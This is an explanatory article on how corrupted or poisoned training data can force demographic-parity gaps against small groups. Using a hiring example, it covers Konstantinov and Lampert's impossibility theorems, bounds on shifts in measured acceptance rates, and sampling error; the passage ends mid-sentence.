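# Data poisoning and demographic parity when a protected group is rare

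## Demographic parity, rare groups and corrupted training data

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for automated decisions. A classifier, meaning a rule that decides whether each person gets a favourable outcome, satisfies it when members of two groups get that outcome at the same rate. Banks, employers and public bodies often use machine learning to derive classifiers from records of past cases. Some of these training records may be wrong, either by accident or through data poisoning, in which somebody falsifies records to change the resulting classifier.

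Small groups are highly vulnerable to data poisoning. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that, for some learning problems, whoever controls the corrupted records can leave the classifier heavily biased unless the fraction of corrupted records is much smaller than the group's share of the population. This holds for any learning procedure, however much data it receives. The damage depends on the corruption-to-share ratio, α/P0, where α is the corruption rate and P0 is the group's share of the population. Corrupting 1% of the records is a modest threat to a group that makes up half of the population, but if the group makes up 1%, there can be as many false records as true ones for that group.

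More data reduces ordinary sampling error but does not help against corruption, because at a fixed corruption rate a dataset ten times as large contains ten times as many false records.

### A hiring example

Suppose an employer holds records of 10,000 past job applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority. Each training record has three parts. The features, x, are what the employer can observe about a new applicant, such as test scores and years of experience. The group, a, is 0 for the minority and 1 for everyone else. The label, y, is 1 if the applicant was actually suitable for the job and 0 if not. A classifier h takes the features and returns h(x) = 1 to invite the applicant or h(x) = 0 to reject them.

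Konstantinov and Lampert use the group only to measure fairness and do not give it to the classifier as a separate input. The classifier may still be able to infer the group from its inputs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that many features, each only slightly correlated with group membership, can together reveal it with high accuracy.

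The employer cares how the classifier will treat future applicants, who come from the true distribution of people (the clean population) and not from the corrupted training file. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the 10,000 original records match the clean population exactly. The minority's share is then P0 = 0.01, and the other group's share is P1 = 0.99.

Two numbers describe how good a classifier is. Its risk is the probability that its decision differs from the true label:

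risk(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y).

Its demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap(h) = | P(h(X) = 1 given A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 given A = 1) |.

Capital letters stand for the features, group and label of a person drawn at random from the clean population. The gap runs from 0, when the classifier accepts both groups at the same rate, to 1, when it accepts everybody in one group and nobody in the other. If the employer's classifier invites 3,960 of the 9,900 majority applicants (40%) and 10 of the 100 minority applicants (10%), its gap is 0.30. If it misclassifies 800 of the 10,000 applicants, its risk is 0.08.

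Risk weighs every applicant equally, while the gap gives the 100 minority applicants, taken together, as much weight as the other 9,900. Suppose the employer switches to a classifier that treats the majority exactly as before but rejects the whole minority. Only ten decisions change, so the risk moves by at most 0.001, which an employer who watches only the overall error rate would hardly notice. Yet the gap rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

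Demographic parity is one contested fairness criterion among several. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort the dozens of proposals into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the dispute over which of them, if any, captures fairness as a moral notion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced one alternative, equal opportunity, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It compares favourable-decision rates only among people whose true label is favourable, here the suitable applicants of each group. This makes the relevant minority even smaller. If 20 of the 100 minority applicants are suitable, the relevant share of the population is 0.2% instead of 1%.

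### What it means to learn

A learner is any procedure that takes a training set and returns a classifier. The set of classifiers it can choose from is called the hypothesis class. The employer's class might consist of the 101 rules of the form "invite everyone who scores at least t on the test", where t is a whole number from 0 to 100. A proper learner must return one of the rules in its class, unmodified. Konstantinov and Lampert study proper learners and put no limit on their computing time.

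A proof that bias is unavoidable has to exhibit particular hypothesis classes, because it cannot hold for all of them. The rule with t = 0 invites everybody, so its gap is zero whatever anyone does to the data. A learner that always returned this rule would be perfectly fair by this measure, but useless for hiring.

Even the best classifier in a class may make mistakes, so the theory compares the learned classifier with the best the class allows. Excess risk is the learned classifier's risk minus the lowest risk in the class, and excess gap is the corresponding difference for the demographic parity gap.

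A learner trained on a random sample may get an unrepresentative one, so it can't be expected to succeed every time. The usual requirement comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner meets it if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, however small, it returns a classifier with excess risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough records and whatever the population looks like. On clean data, a learner that simply picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set meets this requirement for every finite hypothesis class. For the employer's 101 rules, a standard bound shows that about 6,600 records suffice for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

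Fairness-aware learning also requires a small excess gap. That takes more data when one group is rare, because only 100 of the employer's 10,000 records can be used to estimate the minority's acceptance rate. With 100 records, the estimate of a rate near one half has a standard error of five percentage points. With a million clean records, 10,000 of them from the minority, the standard error falls to half a point. Collecting more data can therefore solve the problem of rarity alone, provided the data are clean.

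### The malicious adversary

Corruption needs a model of its own. The one that Konstantinov and Lampert adopt is the malicious adversary, and it works in four steps.

1. A clean training set of n records comes from the clean population, each record drawn independently.
2. Each record receives a mark with probability α, independently of the other records and of its own contents. The rate α is fixed and lies below one half.
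3. The adversary rewrites the marked records in any way at all, changing features, group and label at will. The unmarked records stay as they were.
4. The learner receives the resulting file, without the marks, and returns a classifier.

The adversary knows the learner, the clean population and every clean record, and has unlimited computing power, while the learner knows only the training file. The classifier is judged by its risk and gap on the clean population, so the learner gains nothing by fitting the corrupted records well.

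In the hiring example with α = 0.01, the marks fall on about 100 of the 10,000 records, usually between 80 and 120. Since they fall at random, about 99 land on majority applicants and one on a minority applicant. But the adversary can turn all 100 into minority applicants, with any features and labels it chooses. The file then contains roughly 99 genuine minority records and 100 invented ones, and nothing in the rules of the model helps the learner tell them apart.

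Random marking restricts which records the adversary can corrupt. In a stronger model, called nasty noise, the adversary inspects the whole clean dataset and chooses the records itself. At the same 1% rate, it could overwrite nearly every genuine minority record in the employer's file. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared the two models for ordinary accuracy. They found that an efficient algorithm that copes with malicious noise on every population can be turned into one that copes with nasty noise at the same rate, with almost no loss. For algorithms that need to work on only one known population, the difference in tolerable noise can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The limits on fairness that Konstantinov and Lampert proved for malicious noise also hold for nasty noise, but they left open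 whether the nasty adversary can do more damage.

The model is useful even when nobody is attacking the data. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, also meant it to cover accidents such as a teacher who is sometimes wrong, faulty hardware or a bad transmission line. They argued that such errors may be rare but can corrupt a record in ways that no simple statistical assumption describes. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, add flawed data cleaning, strategic misreporting and populations that change over time, and they cite evidence that unreliable data are often concentrated in sensitive groups. In the hiring example, an innocent mistake could easily have this effect. If an online form listed the minority first and preselected it, and 1% of the majority applicants skipped the question,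 99 people would be recorded in the wrong group.

A guarantee against the worst case covers all of these, since an adversary could imitate any accident and do at least as much harm. But a proof that the worst adversary can force a large gap does not show that clerical errors at the same rate will produce one.

### From accuracy to fairness

Researchers studied the malicious adversary long before they studied fair classifiers. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) extended his framework to training data in which each record has a fixed probability of being an arbitrary error. He suspected that learning would be feasible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li (1988) made this suspicion precise in a conference paper, whose full version appeared in 1993.

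Kearns and Li considered classes that contain a perfectly accurate classifier and asked what rate α of malicious error a learner can tolerate while keeping its own error below ε. Under a very weak condition on the class, α must be smaller than ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, no learner can guarantee an error of α/(1 − α) or less, however large its sample or fast its computer. With α = 0.01, this limit is about 0.0101. Informally, they say that 90% accuracy requires data with less than about 10% error.

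A learner can also get close to this floor. Kearns and Li showed that a classifier which nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough corrupted sample has error below ε whenever α is less than ε/4. The unavoidable loss of accuracy is therefore more than α but no more than about 4α. This loss depends heavily on the adversary's freedom to choose the errors. Blanc and colleagues note that when errors only flip labels at random, many efficient algorithms can still reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any noise rate below one half.

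Malicious errors reduce accuracy roughly in proportion to the share of records they corrupt. An employer with 1% bad records should expect about one to four extra wrong decisions per hundred applicants, and might reasonably accept that.

By 2021 several research groups had shown experimentally that poisoned data could damage the fairness of particular learners, but it was still unclear whether a better learner would have withstood the attack. Konstantinov and Lampert addressed that question in a 2021 workshop paper, *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data*, and in a longer journal version in 2022. They kept Valiant's adversary but asked for a small excess gap as well as a small excess risk. The excess risk was of order α, as in the earlier results, but the adversary can force an excess gap of order α/P0, up to the maximum of 1. In the hiring example α is 0.01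 and α/P0 is 1, so a level of corruption that the employer might ignore when looking at accuracy is enough to move the gap through a large part of its range.

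## How a few false records change a small group's measured acceptance rate

A learning algorithm designed for demographic parity must estimate each classifier's gap in acceptance rates between groups from the training data, and false records distort that estimate. The distortion is easiest to work out for a single fixed classifier when only the records used to measure it change.

Suppose the employer has a classifier that invites half of each group, or 50 of the 100 minority applicants and 4,950 of the 9,900 others, so its true gap is zero. Somebody adds ten invented minority applicants to the file, all with features the classifier accepts. The minority's measured acceptance rate becomes 60 out of 110, or 54.5%. With 100 invented applicants, it becomes 150 out of 200, or 75%. The classifier treats real people as before, but anyone who measures it on the file with 100 invented applicants will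 conclude that it strongly favours the minority.

False records are easy to invent. Demographic parity is calculated from decisions, not true labels, so the label on a false record has no effect on the measured rate. The adversary could copy the features of a successful majority applicant and change the group entry.

In the course of their proofs, Konstantinov and Lampert give an exact formula for the shift. If a group has C genuine records and B false ones, then

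shift = B/(C + B) × | acceptance rate among genuine records − acceptance rate among false records |.

The ten invented applicants change the group's measured acceptance rate by 10/110 × 0.5, or about 4.5 percentage points. The size of the change depends on the fraction of the group's records that are false (10/110) and the difference between the classifier's acceptance rates for false and real records (0.5).

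The same formula applies to accidental errors. The earlier classifier invites 40% of the majority and 10% of the minority, and the online form put 99 majority applicants in the wrong group. The classifier invites about 40% of them, so the minority's measured rate rises from 10% to about 25%. The measured gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15, which hides half of the real disparity. An adversary could hide all of it with only about 50 false records, if the classifier accepted every one, because the minority's measured rate would then be 60 out of 150, or 40%.

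### The largest possible shift

Blum and colleagues bound the shift in the group's measured acceptance rate for any classifier and any strategy of the malicious adversary. They work with proportions of a very large file, so chance fluctuations are negligible. Let r be the group's share of the clean population and F the classifier's true acceptance rate in that group.

1. The adversary's marks fall at random, so every group keeps a fraction 1 − α of its honest records. The group's honest records make up (1 − α)r of the file, and the classifier accepts a fraction F of them.
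2. Let b be the fraction of the file that consists of false records assigned to this group, and let e be the part of b that the classifier accepts. The adversary chooses both numbers, but e cannot exceed b, and b cannot exceed α.
3. The measured acceptance rate is the accepted records divided by all the group's records: ((1 − α)rF + e) / ((1 − α)r + b).
4. Subtracting the true rate F leaves a shift of (e − bF) / ((1 − α)r + b).

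To push the rate up as far as possible, the adversary gives every false record features that the classifier accepts, so that e = b. The shift is then b(1 − F) / ((1 − α)r + b). This grows with b, so the adversary assigns all its false records to the one group and sets b = α. The result is

largest upward shift = α(1 − F) / ((1 − α)r + α).

To push the rate down, it uses only records that the classifier rejects, and F takes the place of 1 − F. Neither F nor 1 − F can exceed 1, so in both directions

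shift ≤ α / ((1 − α)r + α).

This is Proposition 3 of Blum and colleagues. The α in the numerator is the adversary's whole budget, used on one group. The denominator is the group's share of the corrupted file, which is the surviving honest records, (1 − α)r, plus the false ones, α.

For a classifier that accepts half of the group, the general bound is twice the true maximum shift. With α = r = 0.01 and F = 0.5, the sharper formula gives an upward shift of 0.25, which matches the move from 50% to 75% in the example. The shift can come close to the general bound only when the classifier accepts almost nobody in the group and the adversary pushes the rate up, or when it accepts almost everybody and the adversary pushes the rate down.

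Dividing top and bottom by 1 − α simplifies the bound to η/(r + η), where η = α/(1 − α) is the number of false records per honest record. When η is much smaller than r, the bound is close to the corruption-to-share ratio, α/r. It is one half when η equals r, and approaches 1 only when false records far outnumber the group's genuine ones. Each additional false record does slightly less damage than the last. In the example, the first ten false records move the rate by 4.5 points, but a hundred move it by only 25.

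| Corruption rate α | Group share r | α/r | Group's records in a file of 10,000 (genuine + false) | Largest shift for any classifier | Largest upward shift if F = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 4,950 + 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 495 + 100 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 99 + 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 | 100 + 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The first three rows use the same hundred false records. These can move the measured rate by at most two percentage points in a group that makes up half the population, and by up to fifty in a group that makes up 1%. The last row has a tenth as many false records as the first, but the possible shift is more than four times as large.

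Groups get small quickly when an audit combines several attributes. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups in a hypothetical European audit that combines nationality, ethnic background, gender and three yes-or-no attributes. If these groups were equally large, each would hold about 0.04% of the population. If one record in a thousand were false, and all the false records were assigned to one group, they could shift that group's measured acceptance rate by up to 0.72.

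For equal opportunity, Blum and colleagues prove the same bound with r replaced by the share of the population that is both in the group and suitable. In the hiring example this share is 0.2%, so a corruption rate of 1% allows a shift of up to 0.83.

The bound relies on random marking. A nasty adversary, which chooses the records it rewrites, could replace the 50 minority applicants whom the classifier rejects with 50 whom it accepts. This would raise the measured rate from 50% to 100% with half as many corrupted records as the attack that reaches only 75% under random marking.

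### Why the gap takes almost the whole shift

The adversary can change one group's measured rate while barely changing the other's. When all the false records are assigned to the minority, the majority loses only about 99 of its 9,900 records, at random, so its measured rate stays at 50% apart from a tiny chance fluctuation. The minority's rate rises to 75%, which increases the measured gap from 0 to about 0.25. The acceptance rate for the whole file rises only from 50% to 50.5%, which few people would find suspicious.

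The adversary could also use some of its invented applicants to lower the majority's rate, but it would gain very little. Adding one rejected applicant to some 9,800 real ones lowers the majority's rate by about 0.005 percentage points. Even the hundredth invented minority applicant raises the minority's rate by about 0.13 points, roughly 25 times as much.

### Corruption compared with sampling error

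A small group's acceptance rate is hard to measure precisely even when every record is genuine. The standard error of an acceptance rate F measured on m people is √(F(1 − F)/m), which gives the five percentage points for the employer's 100 minority applicants. With that error, a perfectly fair classifier will often show a gap of five points and occasionally one of ten. The majority's acceptance rate adds almost nothing to this uncertainty because its standard error, based on 9,900 records, is half a point.

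In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertain fairness estimates become for small groups. They trained a classifier on US census records to predict high incomes, then estimated how far each group's rate of favourable predictions differed from everyone else's. For 1,522 Black people in the test data, the plausible range for the difference was −0.127 to −0.097, a clear disadvantage. For 12 Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65, it was −0.176 to +0.176, too wide to tell whether the classifier favoured them. For a group of two people, it was −0.190 to +0.488.

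These ranges come from a Bayesian method suited to small samples. The usual large-sample formula gave the group of two a range only 0.012 wide. When a tiny group's measured rate is close to 0 or 1, that formula estimates almost no sampling error, even though two people are very little evidence about a population. Resampling the data, a common alternative, gave the same misleading range.

Many audits ignore sampling error and flag any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues applied this rule to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, using 20 random divisions into training and test data. For one small group, the gap exceeded the threshold in roughly half of the divisions. They also calculated how large a group must be for a statistical test to detect discrimination. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant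 disadvantage, even if all of them are rejected.

In a small group, a few people can change a measured rate substantially. The main test set in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* contained 13 patients over 50, nine of whom had diabetes. One more correct diagnosis among those nine raises the detection rate by 11 percentage points. The fairness method under test appeared to improve detection in this group by 22 points, a difference of two patients.

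Sampling error also tends to exaggerate unfairness. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the disparities between groups are biased upwards, particularly when some groups are small. The demographic parity gap, for example, is an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as unfairness and cannot cancel out. With a standard error of five points, a classifier with no true gap will show an average gap of about four points.

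At the employer's sample size, a small amount of corruption is hard to tell from this noise, because ten false records shift the minority's rate by 4.5 points, about one standard error. But sampling error and the error from corruption behave very differently as the file grows. The following figures assume a minority share of 1%, a true acceptance rate of 50% and a corruption rate of 0.1%.

| Records in the file | Genuine minority records | Standard error of the minority's rate | Largest upward shift from corruption |
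|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 100 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 100,000 | about 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |

With a million records, the shift is about nine standard errors. An analyst whose statistical test assumes that every record is correct would then conclude with great confidence that a perfectly fair classifier favours the minority.

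Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, point out that identical measured gaps can reflect very different true disparities. They propose that an organisation should weigh the size of a gap against the precision of the estimate and the amount of data on the group before it intervenes. Where a gap looks important but there is little data on the group, they recommend collecting more. This is sound advice for reducing sampling error, but if the new records come from the same contaminated source, they will only make a wrong estimate look more certain.

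Minimum group sizes have a similar weakness. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, reports acceptance rates only for groups with at least 100 test records, which excludes the noisiest estimates. But if the test data were corrupted too, false records would count towards the 100, and a group with 60 genuine records and 40 false ones would qualify.

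Konstantinov and Lampert combine both kinds of error in a single inequality, which also allows for chance variation in the number of false records. For one fixed classifier and a sufficiently large file of n records, the measured gap differs from the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

2α / (P0/3 + α) + 2√( ln(16/δ) / ((1 − α)P0·n) ).

The first term is the effect of corruption and does not depend on n, while the second is the sampling error and shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a corruption rate of 0.1%, a minority share of 1%, a million records and δ = 0.05, the corruption term is about 0.46 and the sampling term about 0.05. A hundred million records would reduce the sampling term to 0.005 and leave the corruption term unchanged. The 0.46 is about five times the 0.09 in the first table because the inequality has to cover unlucky draws and shifts in both groups,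 and its constants are larger than necessary. A learner that compares many classifiers needs a stronger version of the inequality that holds for all of them at once.

All these results concern the measurement of a classifier already chosen. They do not show that every learner will end up with a biased one. Some classifiers, such as the rule that invites everybody, are immune to the distortion. A learner might also notice a hundred suspiciously similar applicants and discount them, or use the file in some other way that does not depend on the measured gap. Ruling out every such remedy takes a different kind of argument, such as Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility theorem, which does this for some hypothesis classes.

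## Why no learner can rule out the bias

Konstantinov and Lampert prove their impossibility theorem by describing two populations that call for different classifiers, and an adversary who can make training data from the two look identical. Any learner, however it works, will then behave the same way in both populations, so it must often choose wrongly in at least one of them.

Kearns and Li devised this technique, the method of induced distributions, to prove their limit on accuracy. The induced distribution is the one that the learner's records come from when the adversary corrupts some of them. If two different populations produce the same induced distribution, the learner cannot distinguish between them.

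### Two populations that need different classifiers

The proof needs only four possible inputs. In the hiring example, suppose all the employer knows about a new applicant is which of four colleges they attended. The minority again makes up 1% of the population. To keep the numbers round, suppose one false record is added for every hundred genuine ones, so η = 0.01 and the corruption rate α is 1/101, just under 1%.

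The two populations differ in where the suitable minority applicants studied. In the "college-3 population" they all attended college 3, and in the "college-4 population" they all attended college 4.

| College | People per 10,000 | College-3 population | College-4 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,850 | majority, suitable | majority, suitable |
| 2 | 50 | minority, unsuitable | minority, unsuitable |
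| 3 | 50 | minority, suitable | majority, unsuitable |
| 4 | 50 | majority, unsuitable | minority, suitable |

Colleges 1 and 2, which account for 99% of the applicants, are the same in both populations. Colleges 3 and 4 each account for a fraction η/2 of the applicants, or 50 in 10,000.

The hypothesis class contains two rules. Both invite everyone from college 1 and nobody from college 2. The college-3 rule also invites applicants from college 3 but not college 4, and the college-4 rule does the opposite.

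In the college-3 population, the college-3 rule makes no mistakes. It invites 50 of the 100 minority applicants and 9,850 of the 9,900 majority applicants, so its gap is about 0.49. The college-4 rule makes 100 mistakes in that population, a risk of 0.01, because it rejects the 50 suitable minority applicants from college 3 and invites the 50 unsuitable majority applicants from college 4. It invites the whole majority and none of the minority, so its gap is 1. In the college-4 population, the two rules swap these results.

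The right rule is both more accurate and fairer, so the employer does not have to trade one against the other. Some learners minimise a weighted sum of risk and gap, and the right rule gives the lowest sum whatever the weights. The only difficulty is finding out which population the data came from. With clean data this would be easy, because a single record from college 3 or college 4 settles the question, and the chance that 500 clean records include none is below 1%.

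### Making the two populations look alike

The adversary replaces every marked record with an invented applicant, choosing college 3 or college 4 for each by a fair coin toss. It gives the applicant the group and label that people from that college have in the other population. For example, if the true population is the college-3 one, the invented applicants from college 3 are unsuitable members of the majority.

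For every 10,000 genuine records, the file then contains 100 false ones, 50 from each of the two small colleges.

| College | Group and label | Records in the file | If the college-3 population is true | If the college-4 population is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | majority, suitable | 9,850 | genuine | genuine |
| 2 | minority, unsuitable | 50 | genuine | genuine |
| 3 | minority, suitable | 50 | genuine | false |
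| 3 | majority, unsuitable | 50 | false | genuine |
| 4 | majority, unsuitable | 50 | genuine | false |
| 4 | minority, suitable | 50 | false | genuine |

The learner sees only the first three columns, which are the same in both cases.

Real files vary by chance, so the proof compares probabilities instead of counts.

1. A person from college 3 turns up with probability η/2, and the record escapes marking with probability 1 − α. Genuine college-3 records therefore appear with probability (1 − α)η/2.
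2. Since η = α/(1 − α), this probability equals α/2.
3. The adversary has a fraction α of the records and turns half of them into college-3 records, so false college-3 records also appear with probability α/2.
4. The same calculation holds for college 4. Exchanging one population for the other exchanges the genuine and false records at these two colleges, but every kind of record stays exactly as common as before.

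The adversary handles each marked record separately, so the records remain independent. Any file of n records is therefore equally likely to come from either population, however large n is.

For any learner, let p be the probability that it returns the college-4 rule when it receives such a file. The files have the same distribution in both populations, so p is the same in both. The learner chooses wrongly with probability p in the college-3 population and 1 − p in the college-4 population. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

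A learner that always returns the college-3 rule is always right in one population and always wrong in the other. A learner that tosses a coin is wrong half the time in both, and every learner is wrong at least half the time in its worse population. No learner can therefore meet the PAC requirement here.

Nothing the learner can measure on the training file favours one of the two rules over the other. Each rule misclassifies 100 of the 10,100 records and has a measured gap of about 0.66, although their true gaps are 0.49 and 1.

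The learner could also look for signs of tampering. It would find applicants from the same college with opposite labels, which never happens in either clean population. Blanc and colleagues use the same kind of clue in one of their learning algorithms, because when the correct label depends only on the features, at least one of two contradictory records must be false. Here, the contradictions prove that somebody has corrupted the data, but they do not show which half of the records at each college is false. Discarding all of these records would remove all the information about colleges 3 and 4, and discarding half would require a guess.

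Even a learner that knows the corruption rate, the two possible populations and the adversary's exact method cannot tell which population the data came from. Konstantinov and Lampert note that their result covers methods that repair the data before training, change the training itself or adjust the classifier afterwards, though the final classifier must still belong to the hypothesis class.

The adversary, by contrast, uses very little of the power the model allows. It must know the true population, but does not need to know the learner, inspect the other records or perform difficult computation.

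### How large a gap the adversary can force

The same calculation works for any group share, as long as the corruption rate is not too high. The right rule invites the minority applicants from one small college, who are a fraction η/2 of the population and therefore a fraction η/(2P0) of the minority. It rejects the majority applicants from the other small college, who are a fraction η/(2P1) of the majority, and invites the rest of the majority. Its gap is

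(1 − η/(2P1)) − η/(2P0) = 1 − η/(2P0P1),

where the last step uses P0 + P1 = 1. The wrong rule always has a gap of 1, so its excess gap is η/(2P0P1). Its excess risk is η, the combined share of the two small colleges.

These formulas show why choosing the wrong rule harms a small group much more than it reduces overall accuracy. The wrong rule changes the decisions for a fraction η of the population, whatever the minority's size. Half of the people affected belong to the minority, so the smaller the minority, the larger the share of its members who are affected.

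Theorem 1 of Konstantinov and Lampert states the result in general. For any corruption rate α below one half and any minority share P0 up to one half, there is a finite hypothesis class on which every learner is vulnerable. For each learner, some population with that minority share and some malicious adversary with that corruption rate ensure that, with probability at least 1/2, both of the following hold:

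excess risk ≥ min{ α/(1 − α), 2P0P1 }

excess gap ≥ min{ α/(2P0P1(1 − α)), 1 }.

Kearns and Li had already proved the bound on risk for every class containing two classifiers that agree and disagree in a certain way on four inputs. Both classifiers accept the first input and reject the second, only one accepts the third, and only the other accepts the fourth. The two college rules fit this pattern. Konstantinov and Lampert added an assignment of people to groups under which the same mistake lowers accuracy and widens the gap.

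| Corruption rate α | Minority share P0 | Excess risk | Gap of the best rule | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

At a fixed corruption rate, the excess risk is the same for every group share in the table, but the excess gap is about 25 times as large for a group of 1% as for a group of 50%.

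### The point at which the gap reaches its maximum

A higher corruption rate lets the adversary hide larger differences between the populations, so colleges 3 and 4 can be bigger in the proof. The right rule then invites more of the minority, so its gap shrinks, while the wrong rule still invites none of them. When η reaches 2P0P1, the right rule has a gap of zero and the excess gap is 1, the largest possible value.

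For a minority of 1%, this happens at η = 0.0198, which corresponds to a corruption rate of about 1.94%. In a population of 10,000, each of the two small colleges then has 99 people. The right rule makes no mistakes and invites 99% of each group, which is 99 of the 100 minority applicants and 9,801 of the 9,900 majority applicants. The wrong rule invites the entire majority and nobody from the minority, but its overall accuracy is still 98%. With 198 false records for every 10,000 genuine ones, the adversary can ensure that, in one of the two populations, any learner has at least an even chance of picking the wrong rule over the right one.

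Above this threshold, the adversary has more marked records than it needs, so it leaves some unchanged. This keeps the effective corruption rate at the threshold, and the same proof applies. Kearns and Li had used the same technique, with an adversary who tosses a biased coin to decide when to be "honest". The excess gap stays at 1, and the excess risk in this construction stays at 2P0P1.

The threshold corruption rate depends strongly on the size of the group. It is about 33% when the two groups are equally large and about 15% when the minority makes up a tenth of the population. For very small groups, it is close to twice the group's share of the population.

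Below the threshold, and for a small group, the excess gap is roughly α/(2P0), half the ratio of the corruption rate to the group's share. If an organisation keeps the corruption rate at one tenth of the group's share, the adversary can force an excess gap of about 0.05 whether that share is 1% (with 0.1% of the records corrupted) or 0.1% (with 0.01% corrupted). Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that the gap stays constant unless α = o(P0), which means that the ratio α/P0 shrinks towards zero.

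The formula also limits how many false records the data can contain. Suppose a learner must guarantee, with high probability, an excess gap of at most 0.01 for every finite hypothesis class and every population. If the groups are equally large, no learner can do this with more than 50 false records for every 10,000 genuine ones. The limit is 18 for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and about two for a group that makes up 1%. Data within these limits may still not be clean enough, because the limits apply even to the best conceivable learner. Some actual learners come within a constant factor of them.

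### Which hiring problems the theorem covers

The theorem holds for at least one hypothesis class and population, but many real problems may be easier. For example, if the class includes the rule "invite everybody", the learner can always choose a perfectly fair classifier. Blum and colleagues call the hypothesis class and population in the proof synthetic, and they avoid the result by allowing randomised classifiers, which lie outside the class.

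The employer's 101 test-score rules, for instance, lack the structure that the proof uses. A rule with a higher pass mark invites only people whom a more lenient rule also invites, so no two of these rules can each invite someone the other rejects, whereas the college rules do. Suitable pairs appear once the employer considers two different tests, because some applicants pass only the first and others pass only the second. Whether the adversary can then do serious damage depends on who those applicants are and on which other rules the class contains.

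For an employer with 1% false records and a 1% minority, therefore, no learning method can guarantee an excess gap much smaller than 0.51 without some further assumption about the population, the class or the errors. This does not mean that the employer's own classifier has a gap that large. Restricting the employer to simple classifiers would not be enough by itself, since the class in the proof contains only two rules, the smallest number that gives a learner any choice.

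The table of excess gaps shows another limitation. When the corruption rate is far below the group's share, even the best rule in the construction is extremely unfair. With 0.1% corruption and a 10% minority, the best rule has a gap of 0.994 and the wrong rule has a gap of 1. The theorem bounds the excess gap, which is only 0.006 here, so it would be misleading to say that the adversary turns a fair classifier into an unfair one.

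However, a small variation on the construction gives the same excess gap with a best rule that is perfectly fair. It is enough to let both groups attend colleges 1 and 2. Suppose there are 20 false records for every 10,000 genuine ones, so that α is about 0.2%, and the college-3 population looks like this:

| College | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950, all suitable | 40, all suitable |
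| 2 | 4,940, all unsuitable | 50, all unsuitable |
| 3 | none | 10, all suitable |
| 4 | 10, all unsuitable | none |

In the college-4 population, colleges 3 and 4 swap applicants. The college-3 rule invites exactly half of each group in the college-3 population and makes no mistakes. The college-4 rule invites 40% of the minority and 50.1% of the majority, so its gap is about 0.10. The populations still differ only in the two small colleges, so the adversary can hide the difference exactly as before. Here a corruption rate of 0.2% puts a learner at risk of replacing a perfectly fair rule with one that clearly disadvantages the minority.

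For equal opportunity, Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 2 starts directly from a fair classifier. It uses five inputs instead of four, and the best classifier makes no errors, so it accepts suitable applicants from both groups at the same rate. The result again depends on the share of the population made up of suitable minority applicants. If that share is 0.2%, a corruption rate of 0.1% is enough to force a gap of 0.25 with probability at least 1/2. A rate of about 0.4% forces a gap of 1, provided that unsuitable applicants are at least as common as suitable minority applicants.

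### Bias without any loss of accuracy

In all these examples, the wrong rule makes more mistakes than the right one. An employer that later compared its decisions with reliable information about who was suitable might notice the extra errors and investigate. Theorem 3 of Konstantinov and Lampert covers a case in which there are no extra errors to notice.

The construction changes only the labels at the two small colleges. In both populations, everyone who attended college 3 or college 4 is now suitable for the job. The populations still differ in which group these people belong to.

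| College | People per 10,000 | College-3 population | College-4 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,850 | majority, suitable | majority, suitable |
| 2 | 50 | minority, unsuitable | minority, unsuitable |
| 3 | 50 | minority, suitable | majority, suitable |
| 4 | 50 | majority, suitable | minority, suitable |

The hypothesis class contains the same two rules as before. Each rejects one of the small colleges and so turns away 50 suitable people, which gives it a risk of η/2, or 0.005, in both populations. The learner's choice between the rules therefore cannot affect its accuracy.

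The choice of rule affects who is wrongly turned away. In the college-3 population, the college-3 rule turns away 50 suitable members of the majority, about 0.5% of that group, and has a gap of 0.49. The college-4 rule turns away all 50 suitable members of the minority and has a gap of 1.

The adversary again fills the file with invented applicants from colleges 3 and 4 who have the group membership found in the other population. The two induced distributions are again identical, and every learner chooses the more biased rule with probability at least 1/2 in at least one population. In general, the learned classifier then has the lowest risk in the class and, at the same time,
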